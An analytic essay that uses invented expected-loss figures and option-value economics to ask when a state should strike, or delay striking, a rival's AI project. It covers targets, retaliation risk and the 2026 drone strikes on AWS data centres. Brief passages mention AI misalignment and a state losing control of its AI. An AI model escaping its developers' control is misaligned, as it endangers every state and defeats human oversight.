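# Striking a Rival's AI Project Under Uncertainty: When Waiting Pays and When It Forfeits the Chance to Act

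## What would a leader have to decide before striking a rival's AI project?

An attack on a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project would aim to stop the rival from building AI powerful enough to upset the balance of power between the two states. Writers on international security mainly discuss the United States and China, which lead the field. Both have nuclear weapons, so either would be attacking a country that can destroy its cities. The subject belongs to an older literature on preventive war and raids against nuclear programmes, where the main difficulty is also that the attacker acts on a forecast and may never learn whether it was right.

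Suppose a leader's advisers report that a rival may be a year away from AI that would let it coerce every other power. The armed forces have a plan to hit the rival's data centres, the large sites where AI systems are trained and run. The leader can strike now, wait, or do nothing. Waiting means spending some months on better intelligence and hoping that the plan will still be usable afterwards. Doing nothing means ruling out an attack and living with whatever the rival builds. The two look the same from outside for a while, but a leader who waits still intends to revisit the decision.

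### What kind of AI, and what kind of strike

The advisers' warning could refer to several things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (Burdette and Demelash, 2025, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND). Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its gap with people might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Both terms describe how well a system performs, not what its owner could do to another state.

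The leader's main worry is decisive AI, meaning AI that would let its owner overpower or coerce a rival great power, even a nuclear-armed one. The literature more often uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes to mean the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Decisive AI is a lower bar because the advantage need not last. A leader who expects to be coerced next year would be worried even if the rival's advantage might be temporary. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates have claimed for it: offensive power that no other state could withstand, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack,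 explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Superintelligence might not deliver any of these.

A leader would also have to distinguish preemptive strikes from preventive ones, which politicians often confuse. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the archetype. A preventive strike is meant to stop an enemy from growing stronger when no enemy attack is imminent, as in Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility. International law accepts true preemption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention. Bombing a data centre because of what the system inside may do for its owner next year is prevention, even if the leader's advisers think that date is close.

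### The range of attacks

A leader who decides to act can begin with something other than missiles. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The means include long-range missiles, cyberattack, assassination and psychological warfare. Nearly all of these options have precedents in what states have done, or considered doing, to other states' nuclear programmes.

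Sabotage is covert or deniable damage, by cyber or physical means, short of an open strike. An intruder might corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or a saboteur might wreck a substation. The attraction is that the victim may not know whom to blame, as it would after a missile strike. But sabotage may also do less damage, and it could become harder to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that well-resourced projects with state backing might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. A government that still wanted to stop such a project would have few options left except missiles, which carry a risk of nuclear escalation.

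Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose turning these attacks into a standing threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), their TIME article for general readers, argues that states can deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like such a bid, with open attack as the last resort. A state that expected to lose its project would have little reason to make the bid. Critics dispute whether the threats are credible. The article uses the term "preemptive sabotage", but sabotaging a project that has not yet produced a weapon, let alone an imminent attack, is usually called preventive.

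### Five unknowns

The claim that a rival is "a year from decisive AI" combines two guesses, and the plan to strike adds three more. It helps to judge each guess separately, because evidence about one may be of very little use in judging the others.

A leader would have to decide whether the rival's AI would be decisive at all. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give its owner neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect shield. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a lead might stay small, or that the lagging country might steal the leading country's model. If theft would close the gap, the advisers'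 plan is a poor way to close it. Even if the AI could be decisive, the leader would still have to judge how the rival intended to use it. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary of the United States may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival.

A leader would also have to estimate when the rival's AI could become decisive. Experts writing for the same volume in 2025 gave forecasts that differed by years. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, forecast AI capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Expectations have since moved towards the earlier dates, and Rendall and colleagues report that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Even if it has, decisive AI could still be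 years away. Mueller allows more than a few years for economies and armed forces to absorb AGI, though a project in which AI rapidly improves its own successors might shorten that period. Satellites can show how much computing capacity a rival has, but Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running or what the resulting systems can do.

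The strike itself might fail outright because the rival has put its computers underground, spread the work over many sites, or hidden the site that matters. Wildeford and Delaney raise all of these possibilities and doubt that cyberattacks alone would completely stop a project.

A strike might also hit every target and delay the project only briefly, and the length of the delay matters more to the leader than the number of buildings destroyed. The rival can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Its researchers keep their knowledge, and because a trained model is a set of computer files, a copy stored in another city survives the loss of the building. Military planners could confirm that they had hit every target and still not know whether they had delayed the project by three months or five years.

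The last unknown is how the rival would respond, and it probably has the widest range of outcomes. The rival might do nothing in public, hit the attacker's own data centres, or start a war. Choosing sabotage over missiles does not rule out the worst case, because Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review, a statement of American nuclear policy, as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over the island becomes a war.

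### The simplest decision rule

One crude way to combine these guesses is to suppose that the leader must choose once, today, between striking and doing nothing. The rule needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the rival's AI is decisive.
- L is the loss if it is and nothing stops it.
- C is the cost of a strike, averaged over the ways the rival might respond.
- s is the probability that a strike works, which in this simple version means that the project never recovers.

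Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Striking costs C whatever happens, plus the danger that remains if the strike fails, which is p × (1 − s) × L. Striking is therefore the cheaper course when

p × s × L > C.

If L = 100, C = 40 and s = 1, the break-even belief is p = 0.4. A leader who puts p at 0.5 expects to lose 50 by doing nothing and 40 by striking, so under the rule the leader should strike. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from doing nothing falls to 30, so the leader should hold back.

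These units show only the relative size of the losses. They are not lives or dollars, or estimates for a real war or AI project. Someone who thinks war with a nuclear power would be worse than coercion by it can set C above L, and then no value of p justifies a strike.

*Striking First* makes much the same argument without algebra, finding that an attack becomes more attractive as the threat becomes more certain and as the advantage of striking first grows. In this report's algebra, p represents the certainty of the threat, and s, L and C together determine the advantage.

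Setting s = 1 flatters the strike. The belief that a leader needs rises quickly once the attack might fail:

| Probability that a strike works (s) | Break-even belief that the AI is decisive (p) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 |

At s = 0.4 or below, the rule never recommends striking, even to a leader who is certain that the AI is decisive. It does not take a hopeless plan to get there. Suppose an attack has a 0.8 chance of wrecking the project, but the rival rebuilds and finishes anyway in half of those cases. Then s is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. (This counts a temporary delay as worth nothing, which is too harsh if the attacker can use the time.)

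The value of p needs similar care because it is also a product. A leader might give a 60% chance that decisive AI is possible at all and, if it is, a 60% chance that this rival is on course to build it. Each is more likely than not, but multiplied together they give p = 0.36, just under the break-even point. Doubts about whether the rival would use its advantage would lower L, not p.

The formula uses the leader's belief, so two leaders with the same intelligence file could put p at 0.05 and at 0.7. Mueller thinks stability depends less on how near AGI is than on what decision-makers think about it. In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark (2025) concludes more bluntly from a RAND study of preventive attacks that the risk comes down to whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform everything.

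The rule doesn't take the advisers' "year" into account. It gives the same answer whether the rival is a month or ten years away, and it doesn't include the option of reassessing in the spring.

### Postponement and the fear of being too late

If leaders have the option to wait, uncertainty could make a strike more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract of another paper by Mueller from 2025, says that not knowing what AGI will bring might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger when they don't know how large or close it is.

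The strong thesis tested here is that uncertainty favours postponing a strike, because the harm from war (C) is certain and immediate, while the effects of AGI are speculative and the loss the strike is meant to avert (L) may never have been coming. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to expect leaders to think this way. They suggest that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and also judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms.

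The opposing fear is that waiting forfeits the chance to act. During the months of study, the rival may harden, hide or finish its project, and postponing the decision would then have the same effect as deciding not to strike. The rival's promise of restraint may not help, since a state that is growing stronger can break the promise once it is strong enough. Rendall and colleagues also take this risk seriously. States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a similar gamble would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly in an "intelligence explosion", improving themselves faster and faster. By then the leader might have the evidence but very little time to act on it.

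## Are the stakes of a rival's AGI really more uncertain than the costs of war?

The cost of a strike, C, and the probability that the rival's AI is decisive, p, are both guesses, and so is how long a strike would set the rival back. The case for postponing a strike treats p as a guess, and experts do disagree widely about AI, but it treats C as known.

### The dispute over decisiveness

The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for MAIM, holds that a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers. The paper argues that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and suggests that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

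They separate two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. AI might achieve that by exposing submarines in a "transparent ocean", locating mobile missile launchers, or running a missile defence that could stop retaliation. They add that some superweapons may be impossible to foresee today. They state nearly all of this with "could" or "might" and without a probability, so their argument is about what a cautious state cannot rule out.

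Fearon, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, asks what the owner of AGI would have to achieve before it could overpower a nuclear state. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy relative to its enemies'. Nuclear weapons changed this by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the enormous American advantage in forces has not made the Kim regime give them up. Explosive economic growth from AGI would therefore not be enough. The owner would also need to destroy the other side's weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

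To disarm a well-prepared opponent, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at about the same time. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such an operation. Even with only 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them work is about 37%. Spare capacity would improve the odds, but Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate them, because nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. A cyberattack on the opponent's command systems would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical attacks or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks.

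He thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. An opponent could use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. Even if AGI stopped every missile, the opponent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

Fearon admits he is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear force. He also doesn't know whether an AI could disable an adversary's military networks while blocking every intrusion into its own, which might greatly help a conventional attack for a while. But he has a good reason for refusing to treat every conceivable capability as a real threat. If anything physically possible counts as a threat, the only rational course is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, immediately, and that conclusion is of little help to a leader deciding about one particular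 rival.

His argument is more persuasive against a strategic monopoly than against subnuclear dominance. A cyberweapon that wrecks a power grid leaves the victim's missiles in place, so the outcome depends on whether the victim would risk using them. Fearon compares wars between pre-nuclear powers to wrestling matches and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win an auction if it cares more about what is at stake. On that view, a nuclear state can resist coercion over anything vital. Someone who doubts that a government would risk its cities over a ruined power grid should set p much higher than Fearon would, and probably only a real crisis could settle the matter.

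*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building AGI. The owner would have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, which requires AGI to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. That conversion may sometimes fail. Fearon similarly argues that it takes time, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and trained units before it becomes a military capability.

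Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from the rest

Loss of control and political upheaval could weaken the country that built the system. This should not reassure its rival much, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if one state lost control of its AI, every state would be in danger.

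A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes a more worrying path. If AI capabilities, their use in the economy and the reinvestment of the proceeds reinforce one another, an early lead in AGI could keep widening instead of fading. Fearon would reply that a larger economy doesn't let its owner conquer North Korea. They could both be right, because a country can fall far behind in wealth and influence without ever being invaded. A leader who counts that decline as part of L will find the RAND argument much more troubling than one who worries only about military defeat. Advantages may also shrink as AI spreads. In a paper on international security, OpenAI says the characteristics most likely to matter include the routes by which AI spreads and capability thresholds that could flip deterrence.

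Opinions about p differ so widely that a small change in how much the leader trusts each adviser can reverse the decision. Suppose the leader has two advisers. One has read Hendrycks and colleagues and puts p at 0.7, and the other has read Fearon and puts it at 0.05. (The figures are invented; neither text gives one.) With the break-even point at 0.4, a leader who trusts the advisers equally gets p = 0.375 and holds back. If trust in the more worried adviser rises from 50% to 54%, a difference too small for anyone to measure, p passes 0.4 and the leader should attack a nuclear power under the rule.

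### What shorter forecasts settle

In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions of AGI gave widely varying estimates of when it would arrive, though several noted that forecasts had been getting shorter.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly a considered view can change. Its *AI 2027* scenario depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported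 only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

Forecasts then moved sharply earlier. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the automated researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

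Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the US company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of that outcome below 4%. Their central estimates for the arrival of the automated researcher now range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not firmly explain why the earlier model had been wrong.

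This suggests that a leader may have much less time than the advisers thought in the summer, but it doesn't follow that the rival's AI is more likely to be decisive by the same amount. The milestone is about outperforming a company's researchers, and an AI that does so may still be unable to find a submarine.

In the earlier example, two 60% chances multiplied to p = 0.36. Suppose new forecasts raise the second chance, that this rival is on course to build decisive AI if it is possible, to 90%. Then p becomes 0.54 and the leader should strike. But a leader who agrees with Fearon might put the chance that decisive AI is possible at only 20%, and then the same forecasts leave p at 0.18. If that chance is below 40%, no timeline forecast, however short, can raise p to the break-even point. Fearon says his argument doesn't depend critically on when AGI arrives, though he finds it plausible that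 shorter timelines would bring a greater risk of panicked responses.

A sudden advance could be more decisive than a gradual one because it would leave less time for the countermeasures Fearon relies on, such as hiding weapons and isolating networks. But Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an automated researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a theft would support Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that a lead would last.

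These forecasts also draw heavily on progress inside an American company, so they are more informative for a leader in Beijing who fears the United States than for a leader in Washington who fears China. According to CNAS, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Panellists quoted by the Federation of American Scientists said that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. An American leader would need a separate estimate of how far behind China's developers are, and of whether they are even trying to build the AGI that a strike would prevent.

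### How a rival might retaliate

The possible costs of war are at least as wide-ranging as the stakes of a rival's AGI. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which a subtle, limited or ambiguous attack on an AI project would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but that its location is likely to be unclear in advance, and not only to the attacker. Espionage cannot resolve that uncertainty if the rival's own leaders have not decided how they would respond.

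Past behaviour is an uncertain guide to whether a rival would retaliate. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out retaliatory threats over the past decade, so a rival might not respond to a limited attack. But he also explains why a restrained, like-for-like reply may not satisfy the victim. A state that is losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own AI sector to ruin the leader's more valuable one. To deter such an attacker, the leading state has to threaten something worse than damage to data centres.

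The value C = 40 is an average that conceals all this. One set of invented outcomes that produces it is a 60% chance that the rival does not retaliate openly, at a cost of 5 to the attacker; a 30% chance of a limited exchange, at a cost of 40; and a 10% chance of a major war that may turn nuclear, at a cost of 250. More than half of the average comes from the least likely outcome. If the chance of a major war changes, and the chance of no open retaliation changes to match, the belief that justifies a strike moves a long way:

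| Chance of a major war | Average cost of a strike (C) | Break-even belief that the AI is decisive (p), if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.8 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 64.5 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 89.0 | 0.89 |

Governments have no good grounds for choosing between the 5% row and the 20% row. No state has ever bombed a nuclear-armed great power's AI industry, so there is no record to calculate a rate from.

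The rival can also change C. Mueller mentions that a state might place likely targets near civilians to make attacking them seem more likely to cause escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend keeping AI infrastructure far from population centres. The same missile plan would have a very different C in these two cases.

Uncertainty about the costs is tied to uncertainty about the stakes, because both depend partly on how a nuclear state reacts to a severe non-nuclear blow. If such states will run nuclear risks over vital interests, as Fearon expects, the leader's own country can resist coercion by a rival with AGI, and striking that rival is very dangerous. With p = 0.1 and a 20% chance of a major war, the expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and 64.5 from striking. If nuclear states tend to back down instead, AI-based coercion is more likely to succeed and a strike is safer.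 With p = 0.7 and a 5% chance of a major war, the expected loss is 70 from doing nothing and 27.8 from striking. A leader who doesn't know how nuclear states would react is therefore uncertain about both p and C.

A rival that believes its AI would be decisive would presumably fight harder to protect it, just as it would bid more in Fearon's auction. The projects most worth stopping could therefore be the most dangerous to attack.

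### What happened to Amazon's data centres

A strike's effect on the project is also uncertain, and the war with Iran has provided some evidence. In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data centre. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore'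 Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

The outlook for repairs worsened over the next six months. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's initial warning that recovery would be "prolonged". After an AWS update on April 30, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported AWS's September 15 statement that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS was still working on two other UAE sites. Haranas adds that the company was replacing infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for restoring services.

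A few drones therefore did damage that had lasted more than six months, some of it apparently permanent. Even with engineers on site, the owner needed six months to establish how bad it was. A foreign government judging its own strike from satellite photographs would probably know less.

The work that the buildings supported recovered much better. AWS said most affected customers in the UAE had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. It could not recover data that existed only at the lost sites. Customers needed backups outside the region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, which defeated the standard plan of relying on another zone in the same region.

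The same should hold for copies of model weights. This extrapolates from ordinary cloud customers to AI developers, but it seems fairly safe because a state-backed project that expected an attack would have strong reason to keep copies elsewhere.

Computing capacity is different, because destroyed chips can't be restored from a backup. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and already had other regions customers could move to. But a rival that had concentrated its best chips at one site, and couldn't easily buy more, might lose many months of training. How much s should fall therefore depends on the rival's spare capacity, which the attacker may not know. The first strike may also make a second one harder. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

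The Amazon case offers almost no guidance on retaliation. Iran was already at war with the United States when the drones struck, and it has no nuclear weapons. The leader has to predict how a nuclear power at peace would respond to a surprise attack on its soil.

### Sooner, more familiar and easier to blame

The premise is partly right, because some costs of a strike are close to certain, namely the munitions, the diplomatic breach, and the condemnation of an attack that most governments would consider illegal. In the invented distribution above, even the mildest outcome has a cost of 5, so the leader can count on only 5 of the 40. The other 35 comes from responses that may never happen.

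The damage from a war would also come sooner. Retaliation could begin within hours, whereas coercion by a rival's AI might be a year away or might never come. The damage is more familiar too, because governments know what missiles do to cities and nobody has yet been coerced by a superintelligence. But governments can know how destructive a nuclear war would be without knowing how likely a strike is to start one, and the table shows how much depends on that likelihood.

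Attacking and waiting may differ most in how easily a leader can be blamed for a mistake. If a leader attacks a project that turns out to have been ordinary, everyone will know who ordered the war, but a leader who waits and is later coerced can point to Fearon's chapter and say that serious people disagreed. Leaders therefore have a personal reason to hold back, whatever their country's interest, and they may also give immediate losses more weight than distant ones.

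C is still uncertain, but the speculative nature of the stakes is no extra argument against striking under the simple rule, because the rule already multiplies L by p. At p = 0.5, a loss of 100 counts as 50 because it may never happen. A leader who then reduces the 50 because AGI's effects are speculative is discounting twice for the same doubt.

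## When is it worth waiting for more information?

Under the simple rule, the leader can strike today or never. If the leader can instead wait, learn more and then decide, doubt about the rival's AI becomes a further reason to hold back. Economists call the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open "option value", and they first worked out the theory for decisions about forests and wild land.

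### From forests to factories

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects that might do lasting environmental damage and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict them to some extent. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

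Anthony Fisher later reduced the argument to two periods. In the model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, a planner decides today whether to develop a tract of land, and developed land stays developed. Before the second period, the planner learns what the land will be worth developed (D) and wild (W). A planner who has kept the land wild can then pick whichever is better, which yields E[max(D, W)] on average. (E means the average over everything the planner might learn.) A planner who settles the matter today can get only the better of the two averages. The option value is the difference:

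E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]).

Arrow and Fisher's option value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the values is at least as good as choosing beforehand. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, unlike an older concept with the same name, which is why some writers, including the OECD, call Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value".

The same reasoning applies to business investment. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with the example of a canal through the Everglades. Building the canal is irreversible, while a government that defers it can still build it later, so the government should build now only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. They calculate this margin for a project whose value changes randomly. The investor should wait until the benefits reach ε/(ε − 1) times the cost, where ε is a number above 1 that falls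 as the project's value becomes more volatile. If the value typically moves by about 14% a year, with no upward trend and an interest rate of 2%, ε is 2 and the benefits must be double the cost. Under these conditions, a project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents for each dollar it would cost, because the investor can build it if its value rises and drop it otherwise. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also finds that waiting until the benefits are double the cost can be optimal under reasonable assumptions.

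Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach at length in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher uses their example of a firm that could build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. By waiting, the firm gives up some early sales but avoids building a factory it would regret. Fisher shows that the value of the firm's option to wait has the same form as the one for wild land.

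A reader called dsquared extended the argument from factories to wars in a comment under *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. A government that starts a preventive war loses the chance to start the same war later, perhaps on better terms, and dsquared argued that this loss should count against starting the war now. Bilkic and Gries (2012), in *When to Attack an Oppressive Government?*, likewise model the decision to attack as an irreversible investment.

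### Waiting for a perfect signal

Suppose that p = 0.6, L = 100 and C = 40, and that a strike is certain to work (s = 1). The leader loses 40 by striking now and 60 on average by never striking. Under the simple rule the leader should therefore strike, which reduces the expected loss by 20.

Now suppose that in six months the leader's spies will establish for certain whether the rival's AI is decisive. The window stays open, so a strike will be just as feasible then and no more costly, and the rival can do no harm in the meantime. The leader will strike only if the AI is decisive, so waiting costs

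0.6 × 40 = 24.

That is 16 less than striking now, the better of the two original choices, so the option is worth 16. The whole gain comes from the 40% of cases in which the AI is harmless and the leader avoids a needless war (0.4 × 40 = 16). A larger loss L, say 200 instead of 100, wouldn't change this value, because a leader with perfect information and an open window always stops a decisive project in time.

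The option is worth most to a leader who is undecided:

| Belief that the AI is decisive (p) | Better choice without waiting | Cost of that choice | Cost of waiting for a perfect signal | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never strike | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | Either | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.6 | Strike now | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.9 | Strike now | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Waiting for information can make a strike more or less likely. At p = 0.6, it lowers the chance of a strike from 100% to 60%. At p = 0.1, it raises the chance from zero to 10%, because a leader who would not strike if forced to choose today will strike if the news is bad. Waiting also benefits this sceptical leader, who can then act if the scepticism turns out to be wrong.

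If waiting cost nothing, only certainty would justify striking today. In practice, waiting costs at least the expense of keeping forces ready. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an irreversible project is worth committing to only when the costs of deferring it exceed the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime. Suppose six months of readiness cost the leader 8. Waiting then costs 24 + 8 = 32, which is still less than the 40 for striking today. Striking today is better only if (1 − p) × 40 is less than 8, which requires p to be above 0.8.

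The probability needed to justify an immediate strike has therefore doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8. At p = 0.8, a strike prevents an average loss of 80 and causes a loss of 40, the same two-to-one ratio that McDonald and Siegel found. The example's numbers were chosen to produce this match. If waiting caused a loss of 4, the required probability would be 0.9. Showing that a strike would prevent more loss than it causes, on average, is enough to prefer it to never striking, but not enough to prefer striking today to striking in six months.

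### Waiting for a signal that is often wrong

No intelligence service could promise a perfect answer. Suppose instead that the spies will issue a warning for 70% of decisive projects and, by mistake, for 20% of harmless ones. If the leader strikes after a warning and otherwise holds back, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost if it happens | Contribution to average cost |
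|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI, warning, strike | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 40 | 16.8 |
| Decisive AI, no warning, no strike | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Harmless AI, false alarm, strike | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Harmless AI, no warning, no strike | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0 | 0.0 |

The expected loss from waiting is now 16.8 + 18 + 3.2 = 38, so the option to wait is worth only 2. Almost half of the loss comes from decisive projects that the spies miss.

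This calculation assumes that the leader should follow the signal, which needs checking. Warnings come in 50% of cases (0.42 + 0.08), and the AI is decisive in 0.42 / 0.50 = 84% of those. Holding back after a warning therefore has an expected loss of 84, against 40 for a strike. If no warning comes, the chance that the AI is decisive falls to 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%, and holding back has an expected loss of 36, which is less than the 40 for a strike. So the leader should follow the signal, but the choice is close when no warning comes, because 36% is just below the break-even belief of 40%.

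A slightly more worried leader, with p above 0.64, should strike whatever the spies report, because p stays above 0.40 even if no warning comes. If p starts below 0.16, even a warning can't raise it to 0.40, so the signal is useful only to leaders who start between 0.16 and 0.64. The two invented advisers in the previous section put p at 0.7 and 0.05, so neither would change their advice. But a leader who trusted them equally, and so had p = 0.375, would gain 10.75 by waiting. People who have already made up their minds may therefore see little point in gathering intelligence, even when it is very valuable to the leader who has to choose between them.

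The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. With p = 0.6, raising the share of decisive projects that the spies catch from 70% to 80% would add 3.6 to the option's value, while cutting false alarms from 20% to 10% would add only 1.6. Unlike in the perfect-signal case, the size of L now matters a great deal. When the possible catastrophe is worse, the intelligence has to be better to justify waiting. If L were 200, following the weak signal would bring an expected loss of 56, compared with 40 for striking at once, so the leader should strike at once.

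### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Fisher points out that the option to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because of the other. The case for delaying a strike therefore depends on several conditions holding at once.

Waiting for more information has value only if the leader can't undo the strike. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value for an investor who could always recover the cost of a project. In another Crooked Timber discussion, dsquared wrote that "having started a war, you can't unstart it", and a second reader asked whether the United States could undo the Iraq war by putting Saddam Hussein back in power. Restoring him would not have brought back the people killed in the war. A leader who bombs a nuclear power's data centres can stop bombing, but the rival will still have a reason to retaliate.

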